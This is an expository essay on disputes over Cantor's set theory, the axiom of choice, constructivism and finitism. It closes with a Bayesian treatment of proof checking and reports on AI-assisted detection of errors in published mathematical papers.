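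Cantor and Kronecker made peace that summer and talked at Kronecker's house in October from seven in the evening until one in the morning. Cantor reported hearing only arguments against the actual infinite that the Greek sceptics had made more cleverly. In 1891 he obtained notes from Kronecker's lectures and complained that Kronecker had disparaged his work without attempting to justify the criticism scientifically. The published lectures do contain reasons, though not ones that Cantor would have accepted. Kronecker's replies are mostly lost because an explosion in a salt mine near Göttingen destroyed his correspondence after the Second World War. Historians therefore know the quarrel largely from Cantor's side, and he was ill at its height. Schoenflies thinks that a problem Cantor could not solve contributed at least as much to his depression of 1884 as the quarrel did.

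### Mittag-Leffler's advice

That problem was the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. In August 1884 Cantor thought he had proved it. On November 14 he announced a proof that it was false, and the next day he withdrew that proof as well.

Meanwhile Cantor was writing a long paper for *Acta Mathematica* on the different ways of ordering an infinite set. The journal had already set some of it in type when Mittag-Leffler wrote to him on March 9, 1885, suggesting that he wait. Grattan-Guinness (1970) prints the letter with the lost paper in *An Unpublished Paper by Georg Cantor*. Mittag-Leffler called the main idea very beautiful but admitted he had read the paper hastily. He feared that the new terminology and philosophical style would frighten most mathematicians, and that if the theory fell into discredit,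 people might ignore it until somebody rediscovered it in a hundred years or more. He advised Cantor to publish once he had a striking result, such as a solution to the continuum problem. He also promised to print the paper at once if Cantor insisted, and reminded him that Gauss had been afraid to publish his non-Euclidean geometry.

Cantor thanked Mittag-Leffler and withdrew the paper. Eleven years later he recalled that Mittag-Leffler had called it "a hundred years too early", and suspected him of protecting the journal from the powerful mathematicians in Berlin. Mittag-Leffler's actual words were milder. He had predicted how other people would react to the paper without objecting to any premise or step in it, and his prediction kept it from readers for 85 years.

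### A remark that Poincaré probably never made

Henri Poincaré supposedly said that later generations would regard set theory as a disease from which they had recovered. The logician Martin Davis wanted to use the line in a book but could not find its source, as he recounts in FOM's *Quotation of Brouwer on Cantor*, a message to an email list on the foundations of mathematics. Davis found Poincaré's actual writing about Cantor's infinite numbers much more equivocal. In a reply with the same title, Franzen (2005) called the saying "extremely dubious" and passed on a suggestion that it comes from Poincaré's 1908 essay on the future of mathematics. There, Poincaré discusses contradictions found in set theory and looks forward to the pleasure of a doctor with a fine pathological case. He was describing a fault in the theory that needed treatment, not calling the whole theory a disease.

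Poincaré had been one of the first to use Cantor's work. Schoenflies points to a paper by Poincaré in the third volume of *Acta Mathematica* as the start of the theory's success. Cantor had not noticed the paper, and when he met Poincaré in Paris at Easter 1884, he was surprised that Poincaré knew the theory thoroughly.

### When mathematicians accepted the theory

Other mathematicians were using Cantor's results within about ten years, although the usual story is that he waited a lifetime for recognition. Weierstrass soon used the countability of the algebraic numbers to prove a theorem of his own. In 1883 *Acta Mathematica* printed Cantor's main papers in French translations by Hermite's pupils, and Mittag-Leffler based a major paper on them the next year. In 1897, when Cantor was 52, Adolf Hurwitz and Jacques Hadamard both described uses of set theory in analysis at the first International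 Congress of Mathematicians in Zurich.

David Hilbert fully supported the theory. He put the continuum hypothesis first among the unsolved problems he presented to the Paris congress of 1900. Rowe (2023) explains in *On the Origins of Cantor's Paradox* that Hilbert's second problem was to prove the existence of the continuum by showing that his axioms for it were consistent. In 1925 Hilbert declared that nobody would drive mathematicians out of the paradise Cantor had created.

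These dates suggest that usefulness did more to win acceptance for the theory than the proofs alone. Mathematicians who needed infinite sets to study functions adopted them quickly. Acceptance was also uneven, since a mathematician could use sets of points on a line while doubting Cantor's infinite numbers. Schoenflies says that even Weierstrass was lukewarm about the infinite numbers. The theory was widely accepted before anyone knew whether it was consistent.

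### Russell's paradox

Russell's contradiction of 1902, which can be derived in four lines, showed that Frege's system was inconsistent. Russell found it by examining Cantor's proof that there is no largest infinity, and it is closely related to the diagonal argument.

1. Assume that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it.
2. Then there is a set R of all the sets that are not members of themselves.
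3. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for being in R, so it is not a member of itself.
4. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member of itself.

In Cantor's proof, D consists of the members that do not belong to their partners. If the collection is all sets and each set is its own partner, then D consists of the sets that do not belong to themselves, which is R. Cantor's argument shows that D has no partner, but every set is its own partner, so R cannot be a set. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption in line 1 is false.

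Diagonal Argument's *Set Theory Jottings 2. Cantor's Paradise* (2024) lists the claim that the paradox devastated Cantor among the myths of the subject. He already knew that some collections are too large to treat as sets, and had written to Hilbert in 1897 that the collection of all infinite sizes is one of them. But he had no precise rule for telling which collections can be treated as sets. Mathematics Today's *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026) says the matter had become much more urgent by 1904, when mathematicians knew that ideas they had thought harmless led to contradictions. Hilbert now needed a consistency proof to defend set theory itself.

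The doubters were therefore right to suspect that mathematicians were too ready to treat any collection they could describe as a finished whole, as line 1 does. R also fails Kronecker's test for a definition, because nobody can decide whether R falls under its own condition. Boniface and Schappacher point out that Frege defined the number three using the infinite class of everything that comes in threes, while Kronecker used a single sample, such as three fingers, and so avoided the infinite classes that later produced paradoxes. But Kronecker had not derived a contradiction from Cantor's theory, and his test would also have ruled out much mathematics that has never led to one.

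The paradox did not invalidate the diagonal argument. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms that replace line 1 with the weaker premise that a condition can pick out a set only from the members of an existing set. Given a set A, one can form the set of members of A that are not members of themselves. If this set were in A, the contradiction would return, so it is not in A. The reasoning behind the paradox now proves that no set contains everything. Zermelo's axioms allow Cantor's D, because all its members come from the collection at the start of the proof, and Cantor's theorem follows as before.

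Zermelo also assumed that an infinite set exists and that all the subsets of any set together form another set. Neither assumption is contained in the four lines about 0s and 1s, and a reader who rejects them has no set of all the sequences, and so no size to compare with that of another set.

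## Disputes over which rules of proof are allowed

Zermelo's axioms of 1908 kept Russell's contradiction out of set theory, and he wrote them partly to defend a proof he had published in 1904. Some leading French mathematicians had followed that proof and found no false step, but they rejected it because they thought Zermelo had no right to assume that a function exists when nobody could specify it.

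### Zermelo's well-ordering proof

An ordering of a set is a well-ordering if every non-empty subset has a first member. The usual order of the whole numbers is a well-ordering, but the usual order of the real numbers is not, because there is no smallest real number greater than 0. Some other order of the real numbers might be. Cantor needed well-orderings to compare the sizes of infinite sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo’s Axiomatization of Set Theory*, he wrote in 1883 that every set has a well-ordering, calling this a "law of thought", and later tried to prove it.

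Zermelo's proof of 1904 works for any set M.

1. Assume there is a function γ that assigns to every non-empty subset of M one of its own members.
2. Let m₁ be the member that γ assigns to M, let m₂ be the member it assigns to M without m₁, and so on.
3. Call a well-ordered subset of M a γ-set if each of its members is the one that γ assigns to whatever remains of M after removing all the earlier members. For example, m₁ followed by m₂ is a γ-set.
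4. Of any two different γ-sets, one is always the beginning of the other. They therefore fit together into a single γ-set, L, which contains them all.
5. If L left out part of M, γ would assign a member to that part. Adding this member to the end of L would give a larger γ-set, which is impossible. So L is the whole of M, and M has a well-ordering.

Line 1 depends on the axiom of choice, the assumption that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function picking one member from each. Mathematicians can prove this for finite collections. For some infinite collections, they can give a rule for which member to pick. Bertrand Russell pointed out that one can select a shoe from each of infinitely many pairs by always taking the left one, but that no such rule works for socks. The axiom implies that a selection of socks exists anyway.

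Zermelo's critics rejected the inference from "each of these sets has a member" to "there is a function that picks a member from each". Zermelo called this step a "logical principle" in 1904 and an axiom in 1908, so one can describe his critics as rejecting either a rule or a premise.

### The letters of 1905

Émile Borel objected in print that Zermelo had given no law for making the choices. Borel, René Baire, Henri Lebesgue and Jacques Hadamard then discussed the matter in letters, published as *Cinq lettres sur la théorie des ensembles* (Hadamard, 1905).

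Lebesgue accepted Zermelo's result as a conditional theorem. He wrote that Zermelo had "very ingeniously" shown how to well-order a set whenever one can pick out a member of each of its subsets. But he thought anyone could do this only for sets that people already knew how to well-order. He said the underlying question was whether one can prove that a mathematical object exists without defining it. He called the answer a matter of convention, but thought mathematicians could build solidly only by answering no. In his view, choosing a thing means naming it, and because "life is too short" to name infinitely many things one at a time, one has to give a law. He later added that without a law, Zermelo could not be sure he was talking about the same choices throughout his proof.

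Baire went further, denying that an infinite set resembles a bag of marbles that one person can hand to another. Even when a set is given, he wrote, it is wrong to treat all its subsets as given too. He agreed that Zermelo's assumption contained no contradiction, but thought Zermelo had shown only that we see no contradiction in imagining every set as well-ordered.

Hadamard sided with Zermelo. He distinguished whether a function exists from whether anyone can describe it, and considered the second question a matter of psychology. He also pointed out that if a function must have a description to count as one, there are only countably many functions, because all finite strings of words can be listed by length and then alphabetically. Cantor's larger infinities would then have no meaning. Borel replied that he did use such reasoning, but only as physicists use some of their theories, as a guide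 to results that he would then have to establish by other means.

Hadamard concluded that the letters showed two "mentalities" and predicted that neither side would ever change its view. He saw no mistakes in logic, apart from one inconsistency in Lebesgue's letter.

The two sides could agree on a proof and still disagree about its value. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that the axiom of choice is equivalent to the claim that every infinite set A has as many members as there are pairs of members of A. Jan Mycielski, quoted in *axiom of choice*, recalled Tarski saying that he offered the theorem to the Paris Academy's journal. Maurice Fréchet rejected it because an implication between two well-known propositions was nothing new, and Lebesgue rejected it because an implication between two false propositions was of no interest.

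### Choices the critics had made themselves

Hadamard reminded Borel that Borel himself had used correspondences he could not describe to prove an important result about power series (polynomials with infinitely many terms). Borel had found that most power series cannot be extended beyond their circle of convergence. Hadamard thought the opposite would be true if one counted only the series whose terms follow a describable law. Lebesgue admitted that in his own thesis he had proved the existence of sets of a certain kind while doubting that anyone could ever name one.

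Lebesgue's theory of measure, which generalises length, depends on choice in a less obvious way. One of its basic principles is countable additivity: if a set consists of separate pieces that one can list, its measure is the sum of theirs. In the usual proof, one picks, for each piece, a collection of intervals that covers it closely. This requires infinitely many choices with no rule for making them. Kanovei and Katz (2017), in *A positive function with vanishing Lebesgue integral in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory*, explain that the other axioms of set theory are not enough to prove the principle.

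In one version of set theory without the axiom of choice, the interval from 0 to 1 consists of countable sets A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Each of these has measure 0, so countable additivity would give the whole interval a measure of 0 instead of 1. A function that equals 1 on A₁, ½ on A₂, ⅓ on A₃ and so on is positive everywhere. But for any height above 0, the function exceeds that height on only finitely many of the sets, which together have measure 0. Its integral, the area under it, is therefore 0.

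The usual proof that a countable union of countable sets is countable combines the sets' lists into one. This requires choosing a list for each set, because "countable" means only that a list exists. Some of the critics learned to watch for this step. According to *history of AC*, a message to an email list on the foundations of mathematics, Charles de la Vallée Poussin would not state the theorem in his textbook without adding that the lists must be given explicitly. In a 1905 letter, Lebesgue had already questioned the standard proof that every infinite set contains a countably infinite subset, for the same reason.

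Zermelo answered critics of the axiom of choice in 1908 by listing seven problems that he believed nobody could handle without it. Giuseppe Peano had rejected the axiom because it did not follow from his list of logical principles. Zermelo replied that people draw up such lists by examining the reasoning mathematicians actually use, and that Peano's list was therefore incomplete. He also compared the axiom to the parallel postulate, saying that nobody would ban the theory of parallels just because its axiom is unprovable.

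Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that if the other axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent when the axiom of choice is added. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that, under the same assumption, the other axioms do not imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* says Gödel's proof settled the question of the axiom's soundness. That is true if "soundness" means consistency, but Baire had conceded consistency in 1905 and still objected.

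Common sense does not settle whether to accept the axiom of choice, because both accepting and rejecting it can lead to counterintuitive results. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom to divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces that fit together again as two balls of the original size. Without the axiom, a function can be positive everywhere and still have zero area under it.

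### Brouwer and the law of excluded middle

L. E. J. Brouwer, who also proved Dedekind's conjecture about dimension, argued from 1908 onwards that mathematicians had no right to apply the law of excluded middle to infinite collections. Under this old principle, every statement is either true or false.

The law of excluded middle is safe for a finite collection, because one can check every case. For example, testing seven numbers shows that there is no prime between 1,000 and 1,008. Brouwer's example for an infinite collection was whether the digits 0123456789 ever appear in a row in the decimal expansion of π. Calculating more digits might turn them up, but could never show that they don't appear. Brouwer held that a mathematical statement is true only if someone has a construction that proves it. On this view, asserting "the digits appear or they do not" means claiming that one can either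 find them or prove them absent, and at the time nobody could do either. A computer found them in 1997, more than 17 billion places along, but a longer string can serve as a new example.

Brouwer did not say that the law fails for this or any other single statement. A short argument that he would have accepted rules out such a claim.

1. Suppose that "A or not A" leads to a contradiction.
2. Then A leads to a contradiction, because "A or not A" follows from A.
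3. So A is false. But "A or not A" follows from that too, which gives the contradiction again.

Nobody can therefore produce a statement that is neither true nor false. Brouwer's complaint was only that the law had no justification.

In 1946 Hermann Weyl wrote that mathematicians had abstracted classical logic, which includes the law of excluded middle, from the mathematics of finite sets, forgotten where it came from, and finally applied it "without justification, to the mathematics of infinite sets". Euclid's principle that the whole is greater than the part holds for finite collections and is easily shown to fail for infinite ones, but no one has derived a contradiction from excluded middle. In 1933 Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently proved that adding the law to Brouwer's logic cannot create a contradiction in arithmetic. Weyl was right that the extension to infinite sets needed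 justifying, and this result partly justifies it for arithmetic.

### An existence proof without an example

Can an irrational number raised to an irrational power be rational? A well-known proof that it can uses excluded middle.

1. √2 is irrational. Consider √2 to the power √2, and call it c.
2. Either c is rational or it is not.
3. If it is rational, √2 to the power √2 is an example.
4. If it is irrational, raise c to the power √2. The result is √2 to the power √2 · √2, which is √2 squared, or 2. So c to the power √2 is an example.

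One of the two pairs must work, but the proof does not show which. Brouwer would consider line 2 faulty. He would agree that the proof rules out there being no example, but not that it proves there is one.

In this case there is also a constructive proof, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*. It raises √2 to the power b, where b is the base-2 logarithm of 9, so 2 to the power b is 9. Then √2 to the power b is the square root of 9, which is 3. If b were a fraction p/q, then 2 to the power p would equal 9 to the power q, and an even number would equal an odd one. So b is irrational. c can also be proved irrational, but that takes far more work than the proof above.

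### What a constructivist keeps of Cantor's theorem

Errett Bishop, an American mathematician, rebuilt much of analysis in the 1960s without the law of excluded middle. His version keeps a good deal of what Cantor proved. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) gives a proof that works under Bishop's rules. The proof takes any infinite list of real numbers and produces a real number that is not on the list.

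1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Calculate a₁ precisely enough to confirm either that it lies above the point two-fifths of the way along the interval or that it lies below the point three-fifths of the way along.
3. If a₁ is above the two-fifths point, keep only the first fifth of the interval. If it is below the three-fifths point, keep only the last fifth. Either way, a₁ lies outside the part that remains.
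4. Do the same with a₂ in the new interval, then a₃, and so on. The intervals close in on a number that differs from everything on the list.

Suppose a₁ is 1/3 and a₂ is 0.9. Because a₁ is below 0.6, the interval from 0.8 to 1 remains. The points two-fifths and three-fifths of the way along it are 0.88 and 0.92. Since a₂ lies between them, either test would succeed.

The tests use two dividing points and overlap so that a good enough approximation always passes at least one test. A single dividing point would lead to Kronecker's difficulty with 0.3333.

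When both tests would succeed, though, the result can depend on the approximation. Someone who knows only that a₂ is between 0.885 and 0.925 can confirm that it is above 0.88, and keeps the first fifth. Someone who knows only that it is between 0.875 and 0.915 can confirm that it is below 0.92, and keeps the last fifth. They will end up with different numbers, neither of which is on the list. A mathematician who uses excluded middle can avoid this by keeping the first fifth whenever a₂ is above 0.88, whether or not anyone can confirm it. Bishop instead accepted countable choice, which lets one fix a decision for every number on the list in advance. He thought this harmless because, in constructive mathematics, "a choice is implied by the very meaning of existence". Anyone who proves that each set in a sequence has a member must already have a method of finding one.

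The full axiom of choice, however, implies excluded middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* credits Radu Diaconescu with discovering this in 1975 and gives a short proof.

1. Take any statement A. Let U contain 0, and also 1 if A is true. Let V contain 1, and also 0 if A is true.
2. Neither set is empty, so a choice function picks a member u of U and a member v of V.
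3. If A is true, U and V are the same set, so u equals v.
4. Compare u and v. If they differ, A is false. If they are equal, then u is 1 or v is 0, and either is possible only if A is true.

So A is either true or false. Line 3 assumes that the function's choice depends only on what a set contains, not on how someone describes it. Bishop's methods of choosing may depend on the description, so the conclusion does not follow in his mathematics.

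A constructivist therefore agrees that every list of real numbers is incomplete. Lebesgue had restated Cantor's theorem in much the same way in 1905, saying that whenever someone has a countable infinity of numbers, one can define a number outside it. But constructivists do not accept that the real numbers are therefore a larger infinity. Bauer and Hanson describe a mathematical setting without excluded middle in which no list contains all the real numbers, yet each real number is matched with a different whole number. In ordinary mathematics this is impossible, because one could make a list by going through the whole numbers and writing down the real number matched with each, if there is one. That method assumes that each whole number either has a matching real number or does not, which relies on excluded middle. Without excluded middle, a collection can be impossible to list because nobody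 can tell what belongs to it, rather than because it has too many members.

### A setting where the real numbers are countable

Bauer and Hanson's main result is that even the theorem that no list contains every real number can fail if one gives up both excluded middle and countable choice. They construct a topos, a kind of mathematical universe with its own internal logic, in which one list contains them all.

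The list comes from the logician Joseph Miller. His construction uses programs that can look up the digits of the numbers on a list. Some numbers have two binary expansions, so the same list can have many representations. A program counts as computing a number from the list only if it gives the same number for every representation. Miller constructed a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that includes every number in that range that a program can compute from the list in this way. The method of fifths does not compute a number missing from his list, because it may give different numbers for different representations, as with the two people above. In Bauer and Hanson's topos, the only real numbers between 0 and 1 are those that programs can compute in this way, so Miller's list contains them all.

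The result depends on the definition of "real number". Bauer and Hanson use Dedekind's, in which a real number divides the fractions into those below it and those above it. Another common definition uses a sequence of fractions that approach the number at a known rate. The two definitions agree in ordinary mathematics but not in this topos, where the real numbers defined by sequences remain uncountable. Cantor's diagonal argument about sequences of 0s and 1s also holds there, since it uses neither of the abandoned principles. But without those principles, one cannot prove that every real number has a binary expansion, so the argument no longer applies to the real numbers.

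None of this refutes Cantor. Bauer and Hanson build their topos with ordinary mathematics, much as Beltrami built his disc inside Euclid's geometry. Beltrami's disc showed that the parallel postulate can't be proved from Euclid's other premises, and the topos similarly shows that the uncountability of Dedekind's real numbers can't be proved from this weaker logic alone. They also show that, strangely, intervals in the topos with a total length of less than a thousandth can cover everything from 0 to 1, because one can put an interval around each number on the list of real numbers, each half as long as the one before.

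### Wittgenstein's objection

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that mathematical statements get their meaning from activities that involve them. He did not dispute the steps of Cantor's argument, but he could find only one activity for the theorem to be about. In a passage quoted in Hodges's *An Editor Recalls Some Hopeless Papers* (1998), he imagines a man who tries day after day to put all the irrational numbers into a series. We could tell him, "Leave it alone; it means nothing", because we could always produce the diagonal number. Wittgenstein suggested that stopping this man might be the whole purpose of the method. When Hilbert spoke of the paradise that Cantor had created, Wittgenstein asked why someone else should not see it as a joke.

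The usual reply is that the theorem has a definite meaning whether or not anyone tries to write such a list. It is a statement about every function from the whole numbers to the real numbers, and its proof takes an arbitrary function of this kind and defines a real number that the function misses. The method of proof also has uses other than dissuading people from attempting the list. Alan Turing used a diagonal argument in 1936 to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

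This answers the charge that the theorem is empty. It is less effective against Wittgenstein's other complaint, that a decision about how to use a concept here looks like the discovery of a fact. Cantor proved that no pairing exists, but using pairing to measure the size of infinite sets was his decision. The constructive setting in which every real number has its own whole number shows that "no list contains them all" can be true without "there are more of them" being true.

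### Failed refutations

Over about two decades, the logician and editor Wilfrid Hodges received more than twenty papers claiming to refute Cantor's diagonal argument, and he could publish none of them. Most of the writers were amateurs, and several said they had trained as philosophers. Hodges found most of the writers he spoke to sane.

Many critics of Cantor's proof did not attack his argument. Some said that he should have arranged the whole numbers differently, or should have included numbers with infinitely many digits. Hodges answers that we can learn nothing about Cantor's argument from a different argument that fails to reach his conclusion.

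Two writers made logical errors. One agreed that every list leaves out some number, but denied that it follows that no list contains every number. The other confused "every list leaves out some number" with "every list leaves out the same number", which is absurd because any number can be put on a list. Hodges knows of no recognised system of logic that would support either writer's reasoning.

Others misunderstood the instructions in the proof. One complained that nobody can write out an infinite table. Hodges has some sympathy with this complaint, because a famous textbook by Stephen Kleene tells the reader to write one down. Another objected that Cantor assumes a list exists, although he assumes it only to see what would follow. Another writer assumed that Cantor's argument was valid, followed it to its contradiction, and concluded that the argument must be invalid. Hodges observes that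 this reasoning would work equally well against any proof by contradiction.

Unlike the people who wrote to Hodges, Brouwer stated the rule he rejected, and his reason for rejecting it had nothing to do with Cantor. He gave up every proof that used the rule, including some of his own best work in topology. Hodges's correspondents had no general rule. They rejected kinds of reasoning in the diagonal argument that they accepted elsewhere, and Hodges guesses that they did so because of its conclusion. The diagonal argument is the first proof many people meet whose result matches nothing they have experienced or can picture.

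### Finitism today

Finitists accept every whole number but not a completed infinity of them. They mainly object to a premise, the axiom of set theory that an infinite set exists. But even finitists can keep the core of the diagonal argument. If there is a way to calculate each symbol on the list, the diagonal sequence differs from the nth sequence in the nth place for any n one tries. A finitist can accept this statement about ordinary calculations without believing in a finished list or a finished sequence.

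Ultrafinitists also doubt that very large finite numbers exist. The logician Harvey Friedman challenged Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, a leading ultrafinitist, to say where the numbers stop. Friedman asked whether 2 was real, then 2², then 2³, and so on. Yessenin-Volpin said yes each time, but took longer and longer to answer, and Friedman realized he would never get to 2¹⁰⁰ this way.

Ultrafinitism still has followers. At a conference on the subject at Columbia University in April 2025, Joel David Hamkins argued for understanding it as a kind of potentialism, the view that one can always go on to larger numbers but never has all of them at once. Most current research on weaker rules, however, is not finitist. In their paper, revised in April 2026, Bauer and Hanson use infinite sets freely to study what follows without other assumptions.

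### Whether there is a fact to settle

Mathematicians have settled parts of these disputes with proofs that both sides can check. They showed that the axiom of choice does not follow from the other axioms of set theory, that it adds no contradiction to them, and that Lebesgue's theory of measure needs some form of it.

The remaining dispute looks more like a disagreement about the word "exists". For Lebesgue, a thing exists if someone can define it, and for Brouwer, if someone can construct it. Hadamard required neither. In 1933, Gödel and Gentzen showed how to translate between these ways of speaking. If one replaces "there is a number such that…" with "it is impossible that there is no number such that…", and treats "or" in a similar way, every theorem of classical arithmetic becomes one that a constructivist can prove. Brouwer's theorem that every function defined on the whole interval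 from 0 to 1 is continuous seems to contradict calculus textbooks, but he allowed only functions whose values one can approximate from approximations of the input.

A translation would not have satisfied Hadamard, who wrote that he could not conceive of the numbers produced by infinitely many arbitrary choices not existing. If there is a single definite world of sets, the axiom of choice is either true or false in it, and Cohen proved only that the other axioms do not determine which. That position is coherent, but in more than a century nobody has explained what evidence would decide the question, other than how useful or odd the axiom's consequences are. Lebesgue's description of the axiom as a convention therefore seems closer to the truth.

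A convention can still suit one purpose better than another. A constructive proof that a number exists gives an engineer a way to compute it, which a classical proof may not. Without the axiom of choice, an algebraist can no longer prove that every vector space has a basis. Most mathematicians now use both choice and excluded middle without comment, and the proof checker Lean provides both. They adopted these rules for the mathematics these make possible, much as Zermelo had recommended in 1908, and not because anyone had shown that Borel or Brouwer had failed to follow a step in a proof.

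## When doubting a proof is reasonable and when it is bias

Borel and Brouwer could follow the proofs they rejected, and they named the principle they did not accept. More often, people doubt a proof because they suspect it contains a mistake nobody has found yet. This suspicion can be sensible caution or an excuse for rejecting an unwelcome result, and a short calculation helps to tell which.

### How far a check should move a reader

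Suppose a reader accepts a proof's premises and rules and wonders only whether every step follows. If every step does, the proof is sound and the theorem is true. A reader who finds the theorem very unlikely must therefore think it at least as unlikely that the proof is sound. Suppose this reader's prior is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999.

Somebody then checks the proof and finds nothing wrong. Checks are fallible, since a checker may reject a sound proof by mistake or pass an unsound one. Bayes's rule gives the effect of a pass:

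new odds = old odds × (chance that a sound proof passes ÷ chance that an unsound one passes)

If a sound proof passes a check 95% of the time and an unsound one passes 2% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds that the proof is sound by 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5.

| Independent checks passed | Odds that the proof is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 47.5 to 999 | 4.5% |
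| 2 | 2,256 to 999 | 69% |
| 3 | 107,172 to 999 | 99% |

Counting cases shows why the figure after one check is so low. Of a million proofs of equally startling theorems, 1,000 are sound, and 950 of those pass the check. Of the 999,000 unsound proofs, 2% also pass, which is 19,980. So only 950 of the 20,930 proofs that pass are sound.

A reader who still thinks, after one careful check, that the proof is probably wrong has therefore made no mistake, and neither has a colleague who started at even odds and is now 98% sure it is right. But their views should soon converge as the proof is checked again. After three independent checks the sceptic is at 99%, and someone who still refuses to accept the proof needs a reason other than their initial doubt.

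A very low prior only delays acceptance of a proof that keeps passing checks. A reader who starts at one in a million reaches 84% after four checks. A prior of zero never changes, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. Hobbes swore that the theorem of Pythagoras was impossible, but he changed his mind, so his prior cannot have been zero. In 1834 a reviewer compared Lobachevsky's triangles to a circle with four corners, in effect giving them a prior of zero, which is right only for a proven contradiction.

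### Checks that share a blind spot

The table assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an error missed by one checker is no more likely than any other to be missed by the next. Suppose instead that 1 in every 100 unsound proofs contains a kind of error that every available checker overlooks. Those proofs pass every check, so no number of checks can multiply the odds that a proof is sound by more than 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. The reader who began at 1 in 1,000 can then never get above about 9%.

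*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a recent case. Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Three AI systems reviewed an early draft in twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify, a checking program that Liu helped build, then found an error affecting three places in the paper and suggested repairs. If twelve independent checkers each had an even chance of missing the error, all of them would miss it only once in 4,096 times, so the reviewers probably shared a weakness. OSVerify uses one AI agent to break the proof into pieces and propose possible errors, and another to judge whether each is real. It ran on an older model than some of the reviewers did, which suggests that this method made the difference.

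Liu also reports measured pass rates, which are much worse than those in the table. OSVerify's developers tested it with deliberately weak models on 94 solutions to research-level problems, 59 of them invalid. They allowed at most 5% of the valid solutions to fail. Simply asking a model for its verdict caught no invalid solutions, because the only way to stay within that limit was to pass everything. A vote among sixteen verdicts caught 36% of the invalid solutions, and the best version of OSVerify caught 62%. When a proof passes a check that accepts 95% of sound proofs and 38% of unsound ones, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of only about 2.5. A reader who starts at 1 in 1,000 would need eight independent passes to reach better than even odds, compared with two for the checks in the table.

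### Objections that no check can answer

The calculation suits step objections because it concerns whether steps follow by agreed rules. Rechecking a proof would not answer Brouwer's objection, because he could already be certain that every line follows by the classical rules and still dispute what should count as sound. Until two readers agree on what counts as sound, they are not estimating the probability of the same thing. The calculation also does not apply to meaning objections such as Wittgenstein's, since he did not dispute the steps of Cantor's argument.

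Checking a proof can make a reader certain that the conclusion follows from the premises, but a reader who gives one premise a 10% chance of being true may still have little reason to believe the conclusion. A derivation can also change what someone thinks of a premise, as when Russell derived a contradiction from Frege's fifth law.

### How often published proofs are wrong

Whether it is reasonable to suspect an undiscovered error in a proof depends on how common such errors are. The best-documented count covers 84 reviews of published papers that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, found that Bergman reported an error in a proof or a result in 28 of the reviews, and a wrong result in 11 of those. Two of the theorems were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had also found mistakes.

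Lamport, a computer scientist, published the count to correct his earlier claim to audiences that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems. A third of the papers in the count contained some error, but only 13% had a wrong result. The papers all came from Bergman's own branch of algebra, and Lamport had to judge which slips were errors and which were misprints. He classified one borderline review so that his total would match the one he had reached about 25 years earlier.

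Other evidence also suggests that a flawed proof often has a true conclusion. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, a collection of such cases, repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results are true but perhaps half the proofs are "plain wrong". It also quotes the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota's story about David Hilbert's collected papers. The publishers found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. In three years she repaired everything without much change to the theorems, except for a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis. These are anecdotes, but Liu describes a similar pattern among eleven papers that OpenAI released in 2026. OSVerify found a significant mistake in each paper and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived.

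A hole in a proof refutes the proof but usually not the theorem. One serious exception, on the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's list of failed proofs, is a 2004 argument for the security of an encryption scheme that became an international standard. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu published practical attacks on the scheme.

The Jacobian conjecture shows how a record of failures can justify doubt before anyone reads a new proof. The conjecture is, roughly, that a polynomial map that does not flatten space at any point can be reversed by another polynomial map. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, mathematicians treated the two-dimensional case as a theorem after a 1939 paper, and nobody showed until the 1960s that all the known proofs failed. People kept publishing three to five false proofs a year after that. In July 2026, as Liu recounts, Levent Alpöge and the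 AI model Claude found a counterexample in three dimensions, and a proof checker confirmed it within a day. The two-dimensional case is still open. Someone who dismissed each new proof of the general conjecture unread had good reason to expect an error, and in this case was right.

AI systems now make larger surveys possible. In a study summarised in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the language model GPT-6.1 Sol looked for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 papers posted online between January 2025 and July 2026. It reported a major error that meant reworking a central claim in about 6% of the papers, and an easily repaired error in another 30%. This method can only find false statements, so it misses faulty proofs of true statements.

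Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rate of major errors fell to 1.5% (two papers). Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, thinks some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. He also suggests that AI may have written parts of the newer papers, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. In that case, the author and the checker would miss some of the same errors.

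Even the most selective journals print false statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics (2026)* covers 50 papers, and an AI audit found that seven of them had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which a theorem was false. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged five, including one of his own, and he confirmed the mistakes in all five. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, reports error rates from 3.6% in one field to 13.6% in another, but these are based mostly on unconfirmed AI verdicts, and the paper gives the rate for category theory as both 6.1% and zero.

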